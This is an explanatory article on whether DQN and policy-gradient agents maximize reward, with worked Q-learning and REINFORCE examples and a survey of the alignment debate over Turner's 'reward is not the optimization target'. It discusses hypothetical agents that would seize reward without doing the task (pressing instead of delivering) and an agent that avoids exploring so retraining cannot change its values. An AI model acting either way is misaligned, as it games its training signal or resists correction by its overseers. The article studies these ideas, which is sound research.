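# Do deep Q-learning agents maximize reward? Greedy action selection over learned Q-values

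## How value-based and policy-gradient agents learn and act

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called reward. Textbooks commonly describe the agent's goal as collecting as much reward as possible over time. Many reinforcement learning algorithms that don't build a model of their surroundings are either value-based or policy-gradient. Value-based algorithms learn to predict how much reward will follow each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Policy-gradient algorithms directly adjust the probabilities of actions, making an action more likely when good results have followed it, so the agent doesn't need to predict reward when it acts.

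Deep Q-learning is a value-based method that uses a neural network to predict the future reward each action will bring. Researchers at DeepMind introduced its best-known version, the deep Q-network (DQN), in 2013 and trained it to play Atari video games. A DQN agent picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Whether this counts as maximizing reward depends on what "maximizing reward" means and on how accurate the predictions are.

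### States, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The reward and next state may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one play of a game.

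The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 that arrives one step after the immediate reward adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the return.

A two-state task can show how both kinds of algorithm work. The agent starts in state A, where it can take a small reward and finish, or go on to state B, where it can get a larger reward.

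| State | Action | Reward | What follows | Optimal Q-value (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | take | 1 | episode ends | 1 |
| A | go | 0 | state B | 1.8 |
| B | take | 2 | episode ends | 2 |
| B | back | 0 | state A | 1.62 |

An agent that looked only at the next reward would take the 1. Choosing "go" and then taking the 2 at B gives a return of 2γ, so it is the best policy only when the discount factor γ is above 0.5.

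### Q-values and the Q-learning update

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gave the full proof that it works. The paper defines the Q-value of an action in a state, under a given policy, as the expected discounted reward from taking that action once and following the policy from then on. The optimal Q-values, written Q*, are those of a policy that achieves the highest possible expected discounted reward. An agent that has them "can easily decide what it is optimal to do" (Watkins and Dayan, 1992), because it can take the action with the largest Q-value in its current state without looking ahead. This is called greedy action selection.

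The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

The value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In the two-state task, "take" ends the episode, so its value is its reward, which is 1 in A and 2 in B. The value of "go" is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The value of "back" is 0 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, because the best action after returning to A is "go".

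Solving the equation directly requires knowledge of the rewards and the transitions between states. Q-learning does without that knowledge. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, and after every step it moves one entry part of the way towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves toward the target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The target is bootstrapped because it combines the reward just observed with the agent's current estimate for the next state. When the episode ends, the target is the reward alone.

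Suppose all four entries start at 0 and α is 0.5. Four episodes might produce these updates:

| Update | Episode | State, action | Target | Old entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A, go | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | B, take | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | A, take | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | A, go | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 3 | B, take | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4 | A, go | 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
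| 7 | 4 | B, back | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 |
| 8 | 4 | A, take | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

"Go" gives no reward, so its entry rises only because the entry for "take" in B rose first. The reward of 2 spreads back through the table one step at a time. After update 3, the greedy choice in A is "take", with an entry of 0.5 compared with 0 for "go". An agent that always chose greedily from then on would get a reward of 1 in every episode and never learn the value of "go", so Q-learning agents choose some actions at random. By update 6, "go" has the higher entry in A, and the greedy policy is optimal even though every entry is still too low.

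The target in update 7 uses the value of "go" in A, which was the highest at the time, even though the agent's next move in A was "take". Q-learning estimates the value of acting greedily in later steps, whatever the agent does while it explores.

With more updates, the entries settle at 1, 1.8, 2 and 1.62. The task has no randomness, so a learning rate of 1 also works and reaches these values in four updates if they come in the right order: "take" in B, "go" in A, "take" in A, "back" in B. For tasks with randomness, Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The proof also requires a table with a separate entry for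 each state and action. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations.

### What DQN adds

No table could hold a row for every possible Atari screen. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a Q-network, a neural network that takes in the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one Q-value for each available action. Depending on the game there were between 4 and 18 actions. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to shrink the squared difference between its output and the bootstrapped target:

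$$\left(\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta) \,\right)^2$$

Here θ⁻ stands for an earlier version of the weights.

Three more components keep the training workable. A replay buffer stores past transitions, up to a million frames' worth in the 2013 experiments, and the algorithm trains on small random batches from it. Successive frames of a game look much alike, so random sampling makes the transitions in each batch less correlated. It also lets the network learn from each transition several times. A target network, an older copy of the Q-network with weights θ⁻, supplies the maximum in the target. DeepMind's 2015 version of DQN made this copy a separate component, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its purpose as "slowing down the moving target". Finally, with probability ε, the agent ignores its Q-values and picks an action at random. Mnih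 and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and held it there.

The 2013 agent beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and an expert human player on three, but the convergence proof does not cover it. Changing the weights to correct one Q-value changes the Q-values of other states too, and with them the targets, so one error can cause more. Taking the maximum over Q-values also tends to select overestimates.

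Scores differ greatly in scale from game to game, so during training Mnih and colleagues also turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1. They noted that this could hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. In the two-state task, the same step would reverse the best choice. The reward of 2 in B would become 1, "go" would be worth 0.9, and an agent with perfectly accurate Q-values would take the 1 in A instead. Such an agent maximizes the reward it trained on, but not the score that its designers report.

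### REINFORCE and PPO

A policy-gradient agent has no table of returns to look up. Its network takes in a state and outputs a probability for each action, and the agent draws its action at random from those probabilities. Training then shifts the weights in whatever direction raises the expected return. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In the notation of Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, its estimate of that direction is

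$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \sum_t R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

J is the policy's expected return, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The gradient of the log-probability is the change in weights that would make the chosen action more likely. REINFORCE makes that change in proportion to the return the agent collected after the action.

In the two-state task, let a single adjustable number in each state control the choice. Call them h_A and h_B. The probability of "go" in A is 1/(1 + e^(−h_A)), and the probability of "take" in B is the same function of h_B. Both numbers start at 0, so all the probabilities are one half. Now the agent happens to go to B and take the 2. The return counted from A is 1.8 and the return counted from B is 2. For a choice of this form, Williams showed that the gradient of the log-probability is 1 minus the probability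 of the option if the agent chose it, which here is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, h_A rises by 0.1 × 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.09 and h_B by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The probability of "go" in A climbs from 50% to about 52.2%, and that of "take" in B to about 52.5%. (An exact gradient of the discounted return from A would shrink the change in B by a further factor of 0.9, which the formula above omits, as most implementations do.)

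If the agent had taken the 1 in A instead, the same rule would have made "take" more likely there, because a return of 1 is still positive. The rule favors "go" only on average, over many episodes. Williams's version reduces this noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward. At the starting probabilities, the average return from A is about 1.19. If that is the baseline, an episode that ends immediately with a reward of 1 counts as −0.19, and "take" becomes less likely. The baseline does not change the average direction of the updates. Williams proved that, with one learning rate for all weights, the average update equals the learning rate times the gradient of expected reward. The proof covers tasks in which reward follows each action immediately, and an extension covers episodes with a single reward at the end.

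The computational neuroscientists Fox and Loewenstein point out that the immediate reward cannot replace the return in the formula. In the two-state task, "go" gives an immediate reward of 0, so a rule based on immediate reward would never strengthen it, and would strengthen "take" in state A every time the agent tried it.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. It removes any gain from pushing the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If the probability of "go" starts at 50%, raising it above 60% after a good batch brings no further gain. PPO also commonly trains a critic, a second set of outputs that estimates the value of each state. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large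 Language Models* (2026) describes how, in language model training, PPO uses these estimates to calculate how much better an action turned out than expected. The critic shapes the updates, but the agent doesn't need it to act, so deleting it after training doesn't affect how well the policy runs.

### Three meanings of "maximizes reward"

In the weakest sense, an agent maximizes reward if its designers trained it to get reward. This describes the agent's history, in which some procedure changed its weights in ways that tend to raise return. Q-learning and REINFORCE agents both qualify. In the two-state task, both algorithms produce an agent that goes to B and takes the reward of 2, so someone who watched only the trained agent's behaviour could not tell which algorithm had produced it.

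In a stronger sense, an agent maximizes reward if it chooses actions by comparing predicted returns. It must have a number for each action, those numbers must match the returns that would follow, and it must select the action with the largest number. The Q-learning agent meets all three requirements once its Q-table is finished. The table's entries for A, 1.8 and 1, are predictions that anyone can check by playing the game. The policy-gradient agent's h_A of 0.09 is not a prediction. Many policy networks produce a score for each action and convert the scores into probabilities. Adding 1,000 to every score in a state would leave those probabilities unchanged, but adding 1,000 to accurate Q-values would make them wildly inaccurate. A large policy network might still compute something like an expected return in its inner layers, but the algorithm does not require it.

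The third meaning comes from Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, who calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Turner gives the example of a person who would rather have the reward of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the reward. Because the definition is about choices, an agent can satisfy it without explicitly representing reward or searching for ways to get it.

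The two-state task can't show whether an agent is a reward optimizer, because the action that earns the most reward there is always the one that does the task. The two could differ if the designers give a reward of 2 in B because the action that earns it delivers a parcel, and the agent later meets a new state C with two actions. In C, "press" earns 2 and delivers nothing, while "deliver" drops off a parcel and earns nothing. A reward optimizer would press. Given enough trials of both actions in C, Q-learning would arrive at values of 2 and 0 and greedily choose to press, and REINFORCE would also come to favor pressing. Before any such trials, the agent's choice depends on how its network generalizes from A and B. If its Q-values had come to track parcel delivery, which predicted reward perfectly during training, the agent would deliver. It would not be a reward optimizer, even though its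 Q-values had accurately predicted return on everything it had seen. A policy-gradient agent could press every time without predicting any return.

DQN and policy-gradient agents are both trained on reward, but only DQN's action rule is designed to compare predicted returns. People disagree about whether a trained Q-network's outputs are close enough to real returns for that design to describe how the agent acts. They also disagree about whether, when the outputs are that close, choosing actions by them makes a DQN agent more likely than a policy-gradient agent to be a reward optimizer.

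## The case that choosing the highest Q-value is maximizing reward

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described reinforcement learning programs that gradually learn an evaluation function, which assigns values to states or to actions in states. Bostrom argued that the final goal of such a program, insofar as it has one, is always to maximize future reward. Learning improves the program's estimate of how useful each state or action is for getting that reward. This description fits DQN closely and REINFORCE poorly.

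DQN's training target comes from the Bellman optimality equation, and Q* is the only set of Q-values that satisfies that equation for every state and action. If the agent's Q-values match Q*, choosing the action with the highest Q-value at every step maximizes expected return. A programmer who had Q* and wanted to maximize expected return could not write a better rule for choosing actions.

Small errors in the Q-values reduce return by a limited amount. If every Q-value is within δ of the true optimal value, the greedy action's true value is within 2δ of the best action's. Each choice therefore loses at most 2δ, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and errors of at most 0.01, the greedy agent loses at most 0.2 of return. This bound has no equivalent for the scores inside a policy network, because those scores are not predictions of return.

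Q-values are also in units of reward. If all the rewards in the two-state task were ten times as large, the optimal Q-values would become 10, 18, 20 and 16.2. The best policy would stay the same, so a policy network that had already learned it could keep the same outputs. A probability of 0.9 for "go" has no units, and you can't tell from it whether "go" leads to 2 points or to 20.

### What the convergence theorem requires

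None of this shows that learning reaches Q*. Watkins and Dayan proved that it does, under certain conditions, when Q-values are stored in a table. The condition they considered most important is that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. They added that in a task with randomness, no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition. The trials can come in any order and need not form one continuous path through the task.

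Their proof uses a card game that gives the reward-maximizing view support the theorem alone does not. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate from one step of the agent's experience. The cards are stacked with the newest on top, and the bottom card holds the starting Q-values. To take an action, a player works down the deck to the first card that matches the current state and action, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the learning rate on that card. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state, and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps looking down the deck for another match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the starting Q-value and stops.

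Watkins and Dayan proved that the agent's Q-values, at any stage of training, are exactly the optimal Q-values of this game. A greedy agent with a partly trained table is therefore already maximizing return in the card game built from its own records. As the deck grows, the game's average rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real task, so the Q-values approach Q*. After update 3 in the earlier example, the table favored taking the 1 in A. In the card game at that point, "take" is worth 0.5 because it gives an even chance of collecting 1. "Go" is worth 0 because the card that records the reward of 2 lies above the card for "go", so the player has discarded it before reaching B.

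An agent that stores its experiences can learn from each one more than once. Watkins and Dayan noted that if it reused them infinitely often, it would learn the best actions for the sample it had observed, which may differ from the best actions in the actual environment. DQN's replay buffer is a limited version of this reuse.

The guarantee places few restrictions on how the agent explores. Q-learning is off-policy, which Singh et al. define as meaning that it may update its estimates using hypothetical actions the agent did not take. Designers can therefore, at least in principle, separate exploration from control by having the agent act erratically while it learns and greedily afterwards. REINFORCE, by contrast, learns from the actions of the policy it is improving, so a poor policy also produces poor training data.

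*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) gives a nearly self-contained proof and motivates it by noting that variants of Q-learning lie behind successes such as DQN. However, the theorem covers Q-values stored in a table, while DQN approximates them with a neural network. For a trained DQN agent, the theorem is therefore evidence only of what Q-learning is designed to do.

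Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that real agents won't meet the exploration condition. If a learning algorithm guaranteed the optimal policy, Turner argues, it could force anyone to become a drug addict. The high value of a drug on the other side of the world would spread back, state by state, until the learner set off to get it. This doesn't happen to people, because their learning doesn't force them to try the drug. An AI that tried every action at least once "would quickly kill itself", so real agents won't explore that way, and Turner concludes that the convergence theorems "don't apply even a little". A note added in 2023 limits the essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, but this objection applies to any algorithm whose guarantee depends on trying every action.

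The objection is hard to answer for a robot. It is weaker for Atari, where a fatal move loses one life in a game that restarts, and where DQN keeps taking some random actions throughout training. But an Atari agent can't try every possible sequence of moves. If a reward follows only one series of ten moves, and there are 18 possible moves at each step, an agent acting at random will find it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The basic DQN cannot solve *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where rewards are rare and require long series of correct moves.

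Turner has also described an agent that deliberately avoids exploring. It has learned to seek raspberries, which earn a reward of 1, and a blueberry worth 100 lies at the end of a maze. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would retrain it to seek blueberries, it may stay out of the maze to protect its interest in raspberries. One critic replied that an agent clever enough to predict its own retraining could also predict the reward of 100, and that EfficientZero, an agent that plans with a learned model, would go for the blueberry. A DQN agent can't choose to avoid exploring, because the training code picks random actions at a rate the designers set, and the Q-network's output can't lower that rate. Whether the agent ever finds the blueberry depends mostly on the length of the maze.

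Without the guarantee, an agent can still have accurate Q-values for the states it usually meets. The guarantee matters most for actions the agent has never tried. In a table, the Q-value for such an action stays at its starting value, while a network estimates it by generalizing from other cases. Actions that get reward without doing the task are likely to be untried, since designers try to keep them out of training.

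### Does training select for thinking about reward?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Turner with an argument that doesn't depend on convergence. If an AI system with a sophisticated understanding of the world chooses the actions it expects to lead to reward, it will tend to score higher than if it tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favor choosing actions for their expected reward. The scores differ because reward signals are imperfect. Unless designers are extraordinarily careful, doing the task as intended will sometimes earn less reward than doing something else. Christiano agreed that trained policies are probably not purely optimizing anything and that gradient descent doesn't find the best ones. Christiano claimed only that when one model gets a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect training to find it.

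Turner's essay had already answered arguments of this type in two ways. First, evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success at passing on genes) but produced people who mostly care about other things, so selecting for X doesn't guarantee getting something that pursues X. Second, selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favors seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects to the same degree.

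Christiano responded to the evolution analogy that people do seem to have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that more selection would make it stronger. The analogy shows that the inference can fail, but not how often. The point about red objects holds only while the correlation is perfect, and Christiano's argument is about cases where it is imperfect. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often training includes situations like state C in the parcel example, where pressing earns 2 and delivering earns nothing.

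The evolution analogy also fits DQN less well than it fits a policy-gradient agent. DQN's designers built it to estimate how much reward will follow from each possible action and to take the action with the highest estimate. No animal has evolved a mechanism that estimates how many descendants will follow from each possible movement and carries out the movement with the highest estimate.

Christiano had in mind training that follows an estimate of the gradient of reward, as policy-gradient methods do. DQN's gradient steps reduce prediction error, so they favor networks that predict return accurately. When the data include cases where reward and the task diverge, training directly moves the Q-values toward reward. For example, a Q-network that tracked parcel deliveries would predict 0 for "press", and each trial of "press" would produce an error of 2 for training to reduce. The network doesn't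 need to understand what reward is. But training only gives it a correct value for "press", which is much less than the reasoning about reward that Christiano described, and there is no error to correct if the agent never tries "press".

### Planning agents and stored values

The writer gwern has argued against Turner that reward is the optimization target for many reinforcement learning algorithms. Their exchange prompted a question on the forum LessWrong, *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, which asked for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms optimize reward. None of the answers is about DQN. Most discuss agents that plan, such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi.

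Gwern argues that the training algorithm reveals very little about whether the trained network maximizes reward, because a simple algorithm can train a network that itself runs a more sophisticated one. Suppose one lever pays 1 and another pays 0, and REINFORCE trains a plain network, with no input, to pull the left lever. If the payoffs swap after training stops, the network keeps pulling left forever. REINFORCE can also train a recurrent network, which has a memory, over many such swaps, with the history of its rewards as input. After the next swap, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches to the one that pays 1. Its weights are frozen, but it has learned to infer from its recent rewards which lever pays.

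This is a reason not to simply rank DQN above policy-gradient agents. If a Q-table had entries of 1 for left and 0 for right and was frozen when the payoffs swapped, it would fail exactly as the plain network does. Only the recurrent network responds to a change in reward, and it was trained with a policy-gradient algorithm. A Q-network with the same memory and training could presumably learn to respond too. In this example, the memory and the variety of the training matter more than whether the network outputs values or probabilities.

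Another answer gives best-of-n sampling as an example of optimizing for reward because it searches for the highest-scoring output. In this method, a language model writes several responses, and a second model, trained to score them, picks the one with the highest score. Of the systems discussed, this is the most like DQN, which also scores a handful of options and takes the top one. But the score in best-of-n is itself the reward, while DQN's score is a prediction of future rewards.

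Seth Herd, whose background is in the neuroscience of human decision-making, answered that smart agents with a model of the world will optimize for reward. Herd argued that people do this too, but badly, which is why many say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them perfectly rewarding experiences. For example, the suffering of the family they would leave behind might affect their choice more than all the pleasures to come. Herd later described the smart agents as ones that choose the action with the highest estimated sum of future rewards and estimate that sum fairly accurately. DQN chooses the action with the highest estimate by construction, but the accuracy of its estimates varies from task to task. Herd was also describing agents that imagine outcomes before they act, which DQN doesn't do.

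In a separate LessWrong discussion, one participant grouped DQN with AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as systems with an internal component that searches for actions that maximize a learned objective. "Search" covers two quite different procedures here. For each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations using the rules of the game, evaluates the resulting positions with a neural network, and uses those evaluations to compare the moves available now. If a promising move would lose five moves later, the search can reveal this before the program plays it. DQN runs its network once and picks the action with the largest output, without simulating the next state.

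A change to the two-state task brings out the difference. Suppose a Q-learning agent has learned the optimal Q-values, and then the reward for "take" in B drops from 2 to 1. "Go" is now worth 0.9, so the agent should take the 1 in A. An agent that searches, and has the new reward in its model, would do so at once. The Q-learning agent, acting greedily and updating with a learning rate of 0.5, chooses "go" at the start of five more episodes. In four of them it also walks back and forth between A and B for no reward before taking the 1, because each state's stored value props up the other's. At every step it picks the action with the highest predicted return, and the predictions are out of date. (A searching agent whose model still contained the old reward would also make a mistake.)

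Turner proposes that an agent combining search with learned values optimizes for reward if most of its optimization comes from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion, but not if most comes from its learned evaluation of positions. Turner classifies AlphaZero as not optimizing for reward, noting that it still plays extremely well without its tree search. By this test, DQN is an even clearer example of an agent that doesn't optimize for reward, since it does no search when it acts.

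In gwern's view, this understates the role of search. With enough search, AlphaZero would work through the complete game tree and use the true result at the end of every line, so errors in the network's evaluations would no longer affect its choice of move. Programs of this kind give up territory or pieces when they are ahead because they are rewarded for winning, not for the margin. The network, gwern argues, is only a cache that stores results so the search doesn't have to repeat work, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes.

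The cache argument may be the best defense of DQN against Turner's test. A finished Q-table holds the results that a complete search of the task would give, so picking the largest entry leads to the same action as the search. But gwern's case for AlphaZero also relies on search at run time, correcting the network where it is wrong. DQN has only the cache, so a wrong entry stays wrong until more training changes it.

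## The case that reward only trains the Q-network

Turner's 2022 essay predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents won't come to value their reward signal for its own sake, at least not as their main aim. Many researchers treat a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is, but Turner regards it as a schedule of adjustments to a network and suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a button that updates a robot's network each time the robot puts trash in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever computations got the trash into the bin, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but Turner sees no reason why it would then want to press it, since training has never strengthened a decision made for the sake of an update.

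The note from 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy gradients. Turner had already written in the original text that the choice of algorithm "might matter" for the first claim, but thought it should not matter for the second, provided the algorithm uses reward to compute local updates to the network, as DQN does. Turner later added that the essay had only analyzed the model-free case, but that its lesson applied more widely. None of this is a worked-out argument about DQN, so anyone who wants one has to build it from the algorithm.

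Part of the 2022 account doesn't carry over to Q-learning. A positive return in REINFORCE without a baseline always makes the preceding action more likely, but a positive reward in Q-learning can make an action less likely. If the entry for "take" in B is 3 and the agent receives a reward of 2, a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the entry to 2.5. The reward works like the correct answer to a prediction problem, and the entry changes only because the prediction was wrong. Turner's first version described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. An edit in November 2022 replaced this with the broader idea that reward changes which actions an agent favors in which situations, and that idea fits Q-learning.

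### What the trained network takes in

Reward appears in one place in DQN, as the r in the training target. The network's only input is frames of the game, so after training, a programmer could delete the code that calculates reward and the agent would play exactly as before. The same is true of a policy network trained with PPO.

If we freeze the finished table in the two-state task and then cut the prize in B from 2 to 0, the agent still goes to B and takes the prize. In A, it compares 1.8 for "go" with 1 for "take" and goes to B, where it compares 2 for "take" with 1.62 for "back" and takes the prize. It earns 0 in every episode, when it could have had the 1 in A. Even a prize of −1,000 would not change its choices, because they depend only on the frozen values, which it learned from past rewards.

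If learning resumes at a rate of 0.5 and the agent acts greedily, it collects the empty prize twice and then switches to the 1 in A. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) bases a formal definition of agency on this kind of adaptation. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse that usually finds cheese in the right-hand square starts going left if the cheese moves there and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone alters the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known.

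Kenton and colleagues therefore count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. This supports the view that reward guides the training and not the trained network. The same reasoning applies equally to DQN and PPO, because both stop adapting when training stops.

### An outdated prediction or a missing goal?

One objection to the frozen test is that it can't show that the agent lacks the goal of getting reward, because an agent with that goal would act the same way if its prediction were outdated. Someone who walks to a shop without knowing that it closed yesterday still wants groceries. Similarly, the agent's value of 1.8 was correct when the agent learned it, and nothing has informed the agent of the cut.

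An experimenter has to give the agent the new information and see whether its choice changes to tell an outdated prediction from a missing goal. Psychologists have run tests like this on animals since at least 1981. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a version in which a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then feed the rat until it wants the food less, and count its presses while the lever delivers nothing. The rat should press less if it was pressing to get the food, but not if it was pressing from habit. Moderately trained rats tend to cut back, while extensively trained rats tend to carry on. The 2026 study *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used two flavors of a nutritional drink. Mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of access to the flavor they had been earning than after the same time with the other flavor.

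A 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues, which *Predictive representations* also describes, is closer to the two-state task. People learned that one starting point led to $10 two steps later and another led to $1. They then saw only the second half of each sequence, with the payoffs swapped, before choosing between the starting points. A learner that had stored a single value for each starting point would still choose the first, because it hadn't revisited either one since the swap. A learner with a model of the sequences would work out that the second now led to $10. People's choices did respond to the swap.

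A Q-learning agent can go through the same procedure. Start it in B ten times with learning on, and make it take the empty prize each time. At a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for "take" in B falls from 2 to about 0.002. Now place the agent in A. The entry for "go" is still 1.8, because Q-learning changes only the entry for the action just taken. The agent sets off for a prize that its own table now values at almost nothing. (When it arrives it will turn around, because "back" still has a value of 1.62.)

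This is better evidence for Turner's side than the frozen test, because this time the agent had the new information. By the standards of animal research, its choice in A is a habit. Neuroscientists commonly use model-free learning, the family that includes Q-learning, to model habit, and model-based planning to explain goal-directed action.

A defender of the reward-maximizing view can reply that the outdated prediction is now the one about A. If someone corrects the entry for "go" to 0.81, its true value after the cut, the agent immediately takes the reward of 1. A policy network has preferences rather than predictions of reward, so it has no entry to correct in this way. Predictions of reward therefore do control the Q-learning agent's choices. But an agent pursuing reward should be able to combine "going leads to B" with "B gives no reward", and this agent can't do so until it visits A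 again.

Lack of search is only part of the reason. A Q-value also combines the route and the prize into one number, so an agent that learns something new about either can't update that part alone. *Predictive representations* describes an alternative, the successor representation, which stores predictions of the states that will follow separately from the reward estimates. In the two-state task, an agent using it would store that going to B leads to the prize one step later, with a weight of 0.9, and would multiply that weight by its current estimate of the prize. After ten empty trials, it would take the 1 in A without simulating anything. It would go wrong if only the route changed.

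DQN's replay buffer makes the result less clear-cut. If the buffer still holds old records of moving between A and B, training on them will recalculate the value of "go" from the newer values in B and gradually lower it, even if the agent never returns to A. Old records of the prize giving a reward of 2 will push the value up until newer records replace them. A DQN agent that is still learning might therefore pass the test slowly, but a frozen one cannot pass unless its input contains information about the change.

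In *when is reward ever the optimization target*, gwern argues that if the recurrent network with two levers had such an input, showing which lever gave reward, it would learn to use it and could switch levers without first pulling one that gave nothing. For the two-state task, the input could include the current prize in B. One could train a Q-network on many different prizes, freeze it, and test it on prizes it has never seen. If it predicts return accurately, it should go to B when 0.9 times the prize exceeds 1 (a prize above about 1.11), and otherwise take the 1 in A. A policy network trained on the same inputs might also pass. The result would depend on what each network had learned, so knowing which algorithm trained it wouldn't be enough to predict the result.

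### Experiences the agent never has

In reply to Christiano's selection argument, Turner said that gradient descent climbs toward higher reward in plain policy gradients but not in DQN, where the loss depends on whatever is in the replay buffer. The buffer's contents depend on the agent's actions, which depend on the Q-network, which depends on the buffer's earlier contents. The loss therefore keeps changing during training, and a low loss at one point means only that the network predicts well on the data it has then. Turner also noted that a DQN agent "just isn't updating off of experiences it hasn't had", and thought that policy gradients seemed to face similar problems.

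Turner illustrated this with the raspberry agent from the previous section, which stays out of the maze so that the blueberry can't retrain it. Because the agent has no chance of entering the maze, its expected update toward blueberries is zero.

The critic who brought up EfficientZero added that a planning agent is in the blueberry situation whenever it finds a plan that it predicts will earn more reward than its current one, so EfficientZero wouldn't work at all if it avoided such plans. In Turner's defense, another participant pointed out that a planning agent's choices still depend on its learned value function, which may not match the reward. The critic agreed that a mismatch was possible but didn't accept that this showed mismatches were common.

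In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, points out that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would score the drug highly, but they judge plans with their value function, which gives the plan of taking it a low score. The reward corrects the value function only after someone has carried out a plan, which Byrnes notes is too late for a plan such as editing the reward function.

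A DQN agent would not stay out of the maze for Turner's reason, because it can't choose to avoid exploring. If random moves led it to the blueberry often enough, the blueberry's value would spread back through the maze, just as the 2 in B spread back to A. With γ = 0.9, a blueberry worth 100 is worth more than an immediate raspberry if it arrives no more than 43 steps later. The original DQN would not have learned to prefer the blueberry, because its training turned every positive reward into 1. It would have valued both berries equally and headed for whichever was closer.

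### Reward as evidence of value

On an intermediate view, an agent maximizes its learned estimate of value and uses reward as evidence to improve that estimate. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx proposes a theory of this kind for people and other animals. According to de Font-Reaulx, reward has two roles in standard theories. It corrects the agent's estimates, and it is also what the agent is trying to get. In vision, these roles are separate. Signals from the retina update a person's estimate of an object's distance, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina. Similarly, reward signals would update estimates of a hidden quantity that de Font-Reaulx calls basic value.

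An agent like this has no reason to create its own reward signals, because they would only mislead it about what it wants. It can also revise its estimates by thinking. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even without tasting it.

In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u of each transition, and the agent observes a signal o in place of the reward r. Learning still works if the signal is right on average:

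$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,o \mid s,a,s',\theta\,\right] = u_\theta(s,a,s')$$

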